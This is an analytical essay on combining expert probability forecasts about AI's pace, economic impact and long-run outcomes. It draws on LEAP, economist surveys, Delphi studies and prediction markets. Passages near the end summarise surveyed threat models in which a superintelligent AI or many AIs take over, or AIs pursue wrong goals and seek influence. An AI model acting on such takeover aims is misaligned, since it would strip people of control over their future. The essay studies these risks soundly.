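Only the median keeps the majority's order. With the other methods, the third person's near-certainty outweighs two mild opinions. That is sensible if the third person knows something the other two don't, but not if they are just overconfident, and the percentages alone don't show which is true.

One argument for the mean is that its squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual answers, whether or not the scenario happens. Suppose two people give a scenario 10% and 50%, so the mean is 30%. If the scenario happens, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while the mean's squared error is 0.49. If it doesn't happen, their average squared error is 0.13 and the mean's is 0.09. The difference is 0.04 in both cases because it always equals the variance of the answers.

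That makes the mean better than picking a panelist at random, but other rules may do better. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the mean and the median on forecasting tournament questions, using the first thirty forecasts on each. The median generally had the better Brier score, probably because outliers affect it less. But tournament questions resolve soon, and outlying forecasts on them are often just careless, whereas an outlying forecast about 2050 may be the only useful one.

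The medians of real forecasts can also fail to add up to 100%. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists' median probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress added up to 98.3%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) instead reported means for its scenario questions, because each respondent's percentages add up to 100 and so the means do too.

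The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n answers. It suits panels that will learn more later because, if everyone updates on the same new evidence, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling, which isn't true of the ordinary mean. But a single answer of 0% makes the pooled result 0%.

For unlikely scenarios, the rule used to combine answers can affect the result more than the choice of panel. If four people put extinction at 0.1% and a fifth puts it at 20%, the mean is about 4%, the geometric mean is about 0.3% and the median is 0.1%. Any of these numbers would be accurate in a headline, but nearly useless unless the rule is named.

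### When the answer should lie outside the range

For a yes-or-no question, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) defines *extremising* a probability as moving it closer to 0 if it is below a half and closer to 1 if it is above. For more than two scenarios, an analyst can raise every pooled probability to a power above 1 and rescale the results to sum to 1, which exaggerates the differences between scenarios. The last row of the table above uses a power of 1.5.

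A combined forecast can rightly be more confident than any of the people you asked, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows why. Imagine a coin whose chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen it land heads once should give the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts each report 2/3 after watching the same toss, the combined answer should also be 2/3. If they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the combined answer should be 3/4, which no average of their reports can produce. Similarly, *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) argues that if several forecasters all say 90% based on different evidence, their combined forecast should be above 90%.

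Experts on AI mostly read the same papers and try the same models, so they are closer to the people who watched one toss. Extremising also has a second problem, which matters most for catastrophes. The coin's chance of heads was 50% before anyone saw a toss, so moving away from 50% meant moving in the direction of the evidence. But if two people start with a 1% probability of extinction, and independent pieces of evidence raise each person's probability to 5%, the two pieces together should raise it to about 22%. The usual extremising formula would push the pooled 5% towards zero. An analyst who doesn't know people's starting probabilities can't tell in which direction to adjust.

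Good track records don't remove the difficulty. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) has an example with two weather forecasters, shown here over 90 days:

| Days | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Mean | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 20 of 30 |
| 31–60 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | None |
| 61–90 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 20 of 30 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. For each of them, it rained on a third of the days when they said 1/3 and on two thirds of the days when they said 2/3. But when both said 1/3, it never rained. Someone with a record of many days could learn this pattern and correct for it. Nobody has such a record for AI scenarios, and the forecasts alone are often consistent with many different corrections.

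### Three figures that look alike

"40% for Futurama" could be any of three statistics. Suppose there are only three scenarios, and every panel member gives Futurama 40%, AI-Dystopia 35% and AI-Fizzle 25%.

- The **average probability** of Futurama is 40%.
- The **share of people who rank it first** is 100%.
- The **forecast share of a future vote** depends on what they think of the panel. If they expect 80% of members to choose Futurama at the horizon if it really fits best, and 30% to choose it otherwise, their forecast is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%, or 50%.

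In real surveys, the average probability people give an outcome can differ widely from the share who consider it most likely. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. Experts gave an average probability of 35% to "technology of the century", the level of electricity. Among those who had also answered the year before, 53% gave that level their highest probability. Reporting that "most experts" expect this outcome would be defensible as a count of first choices, but it would mislead readers about the probability experts assign to it. The share of first choices can also change a lot when forecasts change only a little. Among the same experts, it rose from 38% to 53% in nine months, while their average expected level rose by only 0.2 on a scale where the next level up is a full point higher.

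The third statistic is the one behind the dispute, described earlier, over LEAP's "23%" for rapid progress.

### Doubt or disagreement?

An average of 50% could come from a panel whose members all answer 50%, or from one in which half are certain that the scenario will happen and half are certain that it won't. Readers should react to these very differently, because more research might help everyone on the first panel, while half of the second is already badly wrong.

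Statisticians separate the two with the *law of total variance*:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's averages

The variance of a pooled forecast is the average of each person's own variance, which measures uncertainty, plus the variance between people's probabilities, which measures disagreement. For a yes-or-no event, a person who gives probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). If two people say 10% and 50%, their own variances are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, and the variance between their answers is 0.04. The total is 0.21, which matches the variance of the pooled 30% (0.3 × 0.7). Uncertainty therefore accounts for 81% of the total and disagreement for 19%.

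For quantities such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, LEAP asked each expert for the values that the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and mixed all the curves together. Across all the questions of this kind, experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between them 51%. This split depends on the shape assumed for each curve below the 25% value and above the 75% value, where extreme values strongly affect the variance.

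In the economists' survey, by contrast, people's own uncertainty made up roughly 80% of the variance. This may be because the questions were about quantities like economic growth, for which everyone can start from the same decades of statistics. LEAP's questions included newer quantities, such as the share of drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

Karger and colleagues also split the variance by scenario to see what the economists disagreed about. For growth in 2030, disagreement over what the economy would do in a given AI scenario accounted for 16% of the total variance, compared with 0.3% for disagreement over how likely rapid AI progress was. The comparison is a little skewed because they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expected slow progress and another moderate, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts would count as a disagreement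 about economics. Still, the gap is so wide that a finer division seems unlikely to reverse it.

The mixed curve describes the panel's views and is not its best forecast. Both teams point out that mixing forecasts this way can produce a badly calibrated result even if every forecaster is well calibrated.

### Letting people change their minds

So far the organizer has done all the combining. The alternative is to show people one another's answers and let them revise. The best-known procedure is the *Delphi method*, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND in the 1950s:

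1. Panelists answer privately and give their reasons.
2. The organizer sends everyone a summary, usually the median, the range of the middle half and the main arguments, without names.
3. Panelists answer again, and those who stay far from the rest explain why.
4. The rounds continue until the answers stop moving much, and the organizer reports the final median and spread.

Anonymity keeps a famous or talkative member from dominating, and lets people back down without embarrassment.

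Answers nearly always converge as people revise them. In an early experiment, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was a hundred times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end. The estimates were never tested against a real attack, so it is unknown whether the final figures were more accurate than the first ones.

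Delphi has shown encouraging but modest results where researchers could check the answers. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of the studies asked students general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking experts about 2050.

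Whether feedback includes reasons seems to matter. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. Students who saw other people's estimates without reasons gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Sharing reasons gives people something to learn from besides each other's estimates. In the world politics tournament described earlier, forecasters who could discuss questions in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone.

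A common compromise is to have people write down their estimates, discuss the evidence, and then privately give second estimates, which the organizer averages. If the organizer keeps both sets, anyone can later score them to see whether the discussion helped. Researchers have run a Delphi study of AI risks and a long structured exchange between sceptics and people worried about an AI catastrophe. Neither side moved very far in the exchange, which shows that discussion doesn't guarantee that estimates will converge.

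Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used language models instead of experts to estimate the probabilities of possible flaws in an argument that an AI system couldn't help anyone carry out cyberattacks. Outsiders can rerun a panel of models and read all of its reasoning, but that doesn't make its answers accurate. Agreement among models trained on much the same text adds little to one model's answer, because they draw on the same evidence.

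## What do people expect of AI's pace and impact?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides one of the fullest records of what informed people expect from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the panel in June 2025 and plans to continue every month until 2028. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison.

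Each wave of the survey has a theme, such as robotics, security or AI's use in research, and some questions recur in later waves. Because the same people answer again, the institute can see whether they have changed their minds. In a poll with a new sample each time, the average may change simply because different people answered.

### The pace of progress to 2030

LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues used the same three speeds in their survey of economists. In outline, they are:

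| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Shrinks years of research to months or days |
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Business | Tops up an online grocery order | Manages complex business roles | Runs a company like a competent chief executive |
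| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if AI can do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It counts even if no one uses it, since habits, technical problems or rules could hold adoption back. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

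In the first wave, the average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario at the end of 2030 and 23% to choose the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. These are forecast vote shares, not probabilities of the scenarios.

Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that a panel of experts would consider each scenario the best overall match for the true state of AI, which is closer to asking for a probability. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

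Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121 participants. The survey took eight hours on average, and people willing to spend that long on a questionnaire about AI may not think like their colleagues. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and continent made little difference, but no reweighting can correct for interest in the subject.

In February 2026 LEAP put a shortened version of the same survey to its own panel. These are the median answers from both, in per cent:

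| Group | Economists' study: slow, moderate, rapid | LEAP: slow, moderate, rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 40, 50, 10 | 25, 50, 20 |
| AI experts | 30, 50, 15 | 20, 55, 23 |
| Superforecasters | 41, 46, 10 | 26, 54, 15 |
| Public | 30, 45, 19 | 28, 49, 20 |

Every group in both surveys gives moderate progress the highest median probability. All but LEAP's AI experts rate slow progress as more likely than rapid progress, while those experts rate rapid progress as very slightly more likely.

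The ranking of the top two scenarios is less certain than the table suggests. In the economists' study, superforecasters gave slow progress a mean probability of 45% and rapid progress 13%, which leaves about 42% for moderate progress. So their top scenario is slow progress by mean but moderate progress by median. The public's mean probabilities for slow and moderate progress were practically tied, at 40.8% and 41.0%.

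Differences within the groups are also much larger than differences between them. The middle half of the AI experts in the economists' study gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Knowing that someone works on AI is therefore little help in predicting how fast they expect it to advance. Similarly, in LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared its four kinds of expert with one another on many questions. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to do so by chance.

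LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability that economists in Karger and colleagues' survey did. Karger and colleagues suggest that over the winter people may have begun to expect faster progress, because most of the answers to their survey could have come in earlier than LEAP's. The difference could also come from how the two surveys recruited participants, and their data can't separate the two explanations. The public's median for rapid progress was almost identical in both surveys, so if expectations did change, the change doesn't seem to have affected everyone.

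### A ladder of impact for 2040

A world with very capable AI could still look much like today's if people were slow to use it. LEAP therefore also asks about impact, using the *Technological Richter Scale*. Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, devised this scale to rank technologies by how much they change society. Panelists give a probability to each level that AI might reach by 2040.

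The scale has some advantages over the five worlds as a scenario list. Its levels are mutually exclusive and ordered, so a forecast that misses by one level is closer than one that misses by three. But the scale measures only the size of the impact, so a golden age and a catastrophe could both be at the top level.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, with these average answers:

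| Level | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower, technology of the decade or less | Credit cards | About 30% | About 35% |

The experts give level 8 the highest probability of any single level, 35%. But they also give levels 9 and 10 a combined 35%, so merging those two into one level, "technology of the millennium or greater", would have produced a tie. The choice of levels therefore affects the result, as the choice of scenarios did earlier.

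The public expects less impact from AI than experts do. In the first wave, the public gave AI a 43% chance of mattering at least as much as electricity, while experts gave it 63%. The gap probably hasn't closed, because the public's views have changed less since then than the experts' have.

Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The experts' modal scenarios moved more sharply, with the share choosing "technology of the century" rising from 38% to 53%. The most common modal scenario among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38% of first choices, to "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43%.

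A mean and a modal scenario can move quite differently. Here are the probabilities, in per cent, of two invented panelists, Vera and Samir:

| | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, 2025 | 15 | 32 | 31 | 15 | 7 | 7.67 |
| Vera, 2026 | 13 | 31 | 33 | 16 | 7 | 7.73 |
| Samir, 2025 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 8.10 |
| Samir, 2026 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 20 | 20 | 8.25 |

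Samir has changed his mind more than Vera, but their modal scenarios suggest the opposite. He has moved five points of probability from credit cards to the rise of humans, and his mean has risen more than twice as much as hers, yet his modal scenario is the same as before. Vera's has gone up a level although she has hardly changed her mind.

The modal scenario can show whether people are converging on one answer. Suppose half a panel favours level 7 and the other half level 9, and then everyone settles on level 8. The mean stays at 8, while the share whose modal scenario is level 8 rises from zero to 100%. Something similar may have happened among LEAP's experts. Of the experts and superforecasters who returned, 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level, so a lot of movement cancelled out in the mean.

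However, you need the mean to tell whether people moved up or down, because the modal count includes people who reached level 8 from either direction.

The mean also has a weakness, because it treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from agriculture to the rise of humans. On the Richter scale, after which Silver's scale is named, each step represents ten times as much shaking. If the steps on Silver's scale grow in anything like the same way, a small shift of probability towards level 10 matters far more than the change in the mean suggests.

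### What faster AI would do to the economy

Growth and employment are easier to measure than societal impact. Karger and colleagues asked each group for two kinds of forecast: one based on everything they believed, including their doubts about AI's pace, and one that assumed a particular scenario had come true. This table shows the median forecasts, with those that assume rapid progress by 2030 in brackets.

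| Group | US growth, 2030 | US growth, 2050 | Labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (3.3%) | 2.5% (3.5%) | 58.3% (55.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (3.7%) | 3.0% (5.3%) | 60.0% (54.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 58.2% (54.6%) |
| Public | 2.4% (3.5%) | 2.8% (4.5%) | 60.0% (57.7%) |

The growth figures are yearly averages over the five years before each date. The labour-force figures are the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists expected this share to be 61.0% in 2030, or about 59% if AI progresses rapidly.

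Economists give moderate or rapid AI progress a combined probability of 61%, but still expect the economy to grow at about its recent rate of 2.4%. Karger and colleagues report similar probabilities for AI experts (62%), superforecasters (55%) and the public (59%).

Economists' forecasts of AI progress and growth are consistent with each other. The median economist expects growth of 2.0% up to 2030 if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or just under 2.5%. Economists expect a lot of AI progress but not much growth because they think even very capable AI would take a long time to show up in the statistics.

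In their written reasons, they most often pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecasts of AI use fit this view. They expected generative AI to assist with about 10% of working hours in 2030, and only 24% if progress is rapid.

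An extra percentage point of growth is still a large effect if it lasts. By 2050 it would make the American economy about 25% bigger than in the economists' main forecast. The United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. The share of adults in the labour force would also fall to a level last seen well before most women had paid jobs. To estimate how much of that fall would come from AI, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 under slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). The difference is equivalent to about 10 million people. This is only a rough estimate of AI's effect, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

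None of the groups forecast growth close to the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed as possible. Their forecasts may be too cautious, because the survey displayed past growth rates prominently next to the questions and may have anchored respondents to them. Respondents were also uncertain, with the median economist giving an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7% under rapid progress.

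LEAP asked similar questions in its tenth wave, in June and July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The 5% figure is well above the economists' 3.5% and near the AI experts' 5.3%, although the latter two forecasts were only for the United States. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

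The same experts expected developing economies to grow by about 6% even with rapid AI progress, no faster than in the 2000s. Some thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

### Why economists disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's effect on growth mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite. Disagreement over growth within a given AI scenario made up 16% of the total variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030, while disagreement over the chance of rapid progress made up only 0.3%.

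Their invented example shows what would have to be true for Cunningham to be right. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. Overall, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects about 2.8%. If B adopted A's 40% probability and changed nothing else, B's forecast would rise to about 3.8%, closing about two thirds of the gap.

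Pace matters so much in this example because rapid progress has a large effect on growth. The real economists expect a small effect. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only 1.3 points of growth compared with slow progress, that threefold difference in probability accounts for a difference of less than 0.2 points in their growth forecasts. The middle half of those forecasts runs from 2% to 3%, so most of the spread must come from disagreement about other things.

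The comparison with LEAP supports this. LEAP's economists gave rapid progress twice the probability, and their median growth forecast for 2030 was also 2.5%.

Some of the 16%, however, may reflect disagreement about things other than AI. About two thirds of it comes from the slow and moderate scenarios combined, where two economists can disagree about growth because one worries about tariffs and the other doesn't. For the size of the labour force in 2050, the share from those scenarios is about four fifths, and economists may partly be disagreeing about retirement and immigration. Karger and colleagues describe the result as disagreement about the impacts of AI, but their method can't separate those impacts from other influences on the economy.

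Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have pictured different things under the same label. If one economist imagined rapid progress with clumsy robots and another took the description literally, their forecasts would differ because they assumed different AI abilities, but the calculation would treat this as a disagreement about economics. From the written reasons, Karger and colleagues judged this was uncommon. Most people who departed from the description did so in the same way, imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

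Among economists who believe that rapid AI progress would add about one percentage point to growth, arguments about AI's pace hardly affect the forecast. Pace may still matter in arguments between these economists and someone who expects growth of 30%.

### What the heads of AI laboratories say

The leaders of AI companies usually give much earlier dates. In October 2026 *The Free Press Journal* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. According to Digg, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, said on 25 November that the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 was more than 50%, and provisionally 65%.

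Legg's 65% and the economists' 14% for rapid progress don't necessarily conflict. Legg has used "Minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. The rapid scenario also requires robots that can work in any home or factory, and software that outperforms the best human engineers. Someone could therefore believe that Minimal AGI is nearly certain by 2028 and still expect the moderate scenario to be the best match in 2030.

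LEAP's eighth wave included a question closer to Legg's. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question was whether most LEAP panelists would agree, at some time before 2100, that such a system existed.

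The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these last two figures by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

| | Legg | LEAP's experts |
|---|---|---|
| What AI must match | What people can typically do | The top tenth of professionals |
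| Limit on cost | None stated | Five times human labour |
| Who decides | Nobody named | A majority of the panel |
| Forecast | 65% before 2028 | About 20% by 2039 |

Almost any system that met LEAP's definition would also meet Legg's, so the panel's probability ought to be lower. Both forecasts could be reasonable if AI took more than a decade to get from the level of a typical person to that of a top professional. Few people who share Legg's optimism are likely to believe that, so there is probably a real disagreement as well as a difference in definitions. The size of that disagreement is unknown because nobody has asked Legg and the panel the same question. Legg also spoke half a year after the LEAP survey, and the experts may have revised their views since.

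The forecasts also come from people selected in different ways. LEAP invites hundreds of experts and reports their median answer, whereas a company founder decides when to make a public prediction, and journalists decide which predictions to report. One panelist as confident as Legg would not visibly change the median. Laboratory leaders see new models before anyone else, which should help most with a date as close as 2028, but they also have an interest in persuading investors that their products will be very powerful.

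Their economic warnings are easier to compare with survey answers, because everyone measures unemployment in roughly the same way. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 5% in 2030, and 6% if AI progress was rapid. These statements still don't quite contradict each other, because Amodei said what could happen without giving a probability, while the economists gave the level they thought unemployment was equally likely to be above or below.

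## Which good and bad outcomes of AI do people think likeliest?

Aaronson and Barak's five worlds separate futures that are good for people from bad ones, which forecasts of AI's pace and impact do not. Three groups of forecasters have put percentages on these worlds, one on Metaculus and two on Manifold. The Metaculus question had 230 forecasters in mid-2025. The newer Manifold market had 77 traders at a recent count, and the older one had 69.

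| World | Metaculus, for 2050 | Newer Manifold market, for 2150 | Older Manifold market, for 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20.0% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |

All three groups consider a good future more likely than a bad one. On Metaculus, Futurama and Singularia together get 47%, against 41% for AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse. The split is 74% to 16% in the newer Manifold market and 55% to 39% in the older one. But the groups rank the individual worlds very differently. Singularia comes first in one Manifold market and third in the other. The order at the top has been steadier on Metaculus, where Futurama still led in late 2025 with 31%, followed by AI-Dystopia with 24% and Singularia with 19%.

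The different horizons may explain part of the gap between the sites. A later date gives AI more time to transform civilization, and the two worlds in which it does so get 45% and 49% on Manifold but 36.5% on Metaculus. AI-Dystopia may also look more likely for 2050 than for 2150 if people expect it to be temporary. One Manifold trader disagreed, arguing that a dictatorship run by AI could last forever. Different people answered on each site, though, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the dates.

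The horizon can't explain why the two Manifold markets differ from each other. They give nearly identical probabilities for Futurama, for AI-Dystopia and for a transformed civilization overall. They differ on whether AIs powerful enough to transform civilization would be kind. The newer market implies an 84% chance of Singularia if civilization is transformed, while the older one implies 39%.

### Why the market prices are weak evidence

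That looks like a deep disagreement about the nature of AI, but it may come down to a few trades. These are the older market's prices on Manifold at four different times:

| Traders so far | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | AI-Fizzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% | 5% |
| 51 | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% | 20% |
| 55 | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 69 | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 6% |

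Three different worlds have each had the highest probability at some point. Between the second and third rows, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% while people traded only about 350 units of play money, less than the 1,000 that Manifold gives every new user. One trader later said that 1.2% was far too low for AI-Fizzle and bet 4 units on that view.

In a busy market, traders would close the gap between the two Singularia prices for profit. You could buy a Singularia share for 19 cents in the older market and bet against Singularia for 62 cents in the newer one. If both markets resolve the same way, one of the two bets pays a dollar, for a profit of 19 cents on 81. But you would have to wait until 2150, so the return is less than 0.2% a year. A trader who noticed the duplicate market pointed out both the arbitrage opportunity and the wait, which the trader put at 120 years.

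The two markets might resolve differently anyway, because the moderators will decide one and the creator will decide the other. Traders have asked what happens if there are several AI gods and only some are benevolent, and whether growing inequality is enough for AI-Dystopia. Another trader joked that a real AI dystopia would force the market to pay out on Singularia. The older market's creator also plans to use the final prices as a guide to the answer. Traders therefore have an incentive to predict what other traders will believe, which could differ from what will happen.

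Paperclipalypse has the most misleading price. Its shares pay out only if nobody is left to collect, so a trader who cares only about profit should sell them at any price above zero. This should push the price below the probability traders assign to the outcome. But a trader who sells at 30 cents ties up 70 cents for more than a century to earn 30, or about 0.3% a year, so few people have a reason to correct an alarmist bet. The price could therefore be too low or too high. When someone on the newer market asked why anyone would buy, the answer was that buyers might expect the price to rise.

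Markets on smaller disasters avoid some of this, since most traders would survive to be paid. *scrooge mcduck's shortform* offered several markets on different numbers of deaths from AI. Such markets still need a rule for which deaths count as caused by AI. A reader asked whether deaths would count if a laboratory designed a pathogen with AI's help and accidentally started a pandemic, and the markets' creator hadn't yet decided.

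### If AI causes a catastrophe, how will it happen?

Some exercises leave out the good futures and compare only the routes to disaster. In 2021 a team of researchers sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They had to assume that AI had caused an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then divided 100% among "other scenarios" and five routes:

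- One superintelligent AI takes over.
- Many AIs gain influence and eventually seize control.
- People hand more and more decisions to AIs that pursue easily measured goals, and gradually lose control of the future.
- AI contributes to a devastating war.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

Respondents gave each of the five scenarios a median probability between 10% and 12.5%, and gave "other scenarios" 20%. The means were between 15% and 18% for the five, and 25% for "other". The catch-all's first place is striking because people usually give catch-alls too little probability. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which nobody had written about publicly.

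Few respondents thought the routes were about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. About three quarters of them gave at least one route 5% or less, and every route was given 70% or more by at least one respondent. Respondents weren't confident in these views, with a median confidence rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

All these percentages are conditional on a catastrophe. Suppose two people both give war 15%, but one thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50% and the other thinks it is 0.1%. The survey can't distinguish them, even though the first puts the overall chance of catastrophe through war at 7.5% and the second puts it at 0.015%.

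It also defined "caused" loosely, to cover any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. The organizers said they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear.

The survey is now useful mainly as a record of what specialists thought before ChatGPT. By then, 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate of the probability of a takeover by a single superintelligent AI since entering the field, perhaps because other scenarios had come to seem more likely.

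A more recent Manifold market asks how AI will kill everyone, if it does. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* reports that the leading answer was a slow squeeze, in which AI gradually takes over the world's resources, followed by an engineered pandemic. Because the market is conditional on everyone being dead, it works only as an opinion poll. Kendiukhov had also just opened a market on which organization would be responsible, but noted that its probabilities were meaningless because nobody had traded yet.

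### Building scenarios from ranked parts

Another approach is to have people judge the parts of a scenario separately and have a computer combine them. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, with 47 possible conditions in total. One dimension is *takeoff speed*, or how quickly AI goes from modest abilities to extreme ones. Its conditions range from a slow takeoff over decades to a fast one over hours or weeks. Experts rated how likely each condition was and how it would affect security and stability.

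Taking one condition from each dimension gives more than 15 million possible scenarios. The method, called *general morphological analysis*, removes pairs of conditions that contradict each other and groups the remaining scenarios into a manageable number of futures. Kilian and colleagues summarize the experts' ratings in words. The experts were less confident about a future with one powerful AI agent than about one with many interacting agents. They were also more concerned about AIs that pursue the wrong goals or seek influence.

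Experts gave their ratings on a verbal scale, which Kilian and colleagues adapted from a risk-management toolkit by MITRE, an American research organization. The survey form, *Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter*, has two different translations of the scale into percentages:

| Label | At the top of the form | Above the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 91–100% |
| Likely, or somewhat likely | 60–80% | 61–90% |
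| Even chance | 40–60% | 41–60% |
| Unlikely, or somewhat unlikely | 20–40% | 11–40% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 15% chance should choose "very unlikely" by the first version and "unlikely" by the second. The horizon is unclear too. One heading gives a year between 2030 and 2100, the text below it gives 2030 to 2070, and respondents are then told to ignore the date. They must also assume that AI will become able to improve itself this century, so the ratings leave out much of what could happen in a world like AI-Fizzle.

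According to its own description, the form is for exploring scenarios rather than forecasting, which is a fair defence of rough categories. A more serious problem is that the model scores a pair of conditions by averaging their ratings. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and the current approach to AI has a 60% chance of leading to advanced systems. Their average is 40%, but the chance of both can't be more than 20%. The averages may help sort scenarios into groups, but reading them as probabilities would break the conjunction rule.

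### Which harms worry specialists most?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study, run from September to November 2025, in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of harm, from toxic content to AIs that pursue their own goals. For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how bad the harm might be over the next five years.

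They did this twice. The first time, they assumed that governments and organizations would carry on as before, with no new measures against AI risks. The second time, they assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. These were the five most severe risks without new measures:

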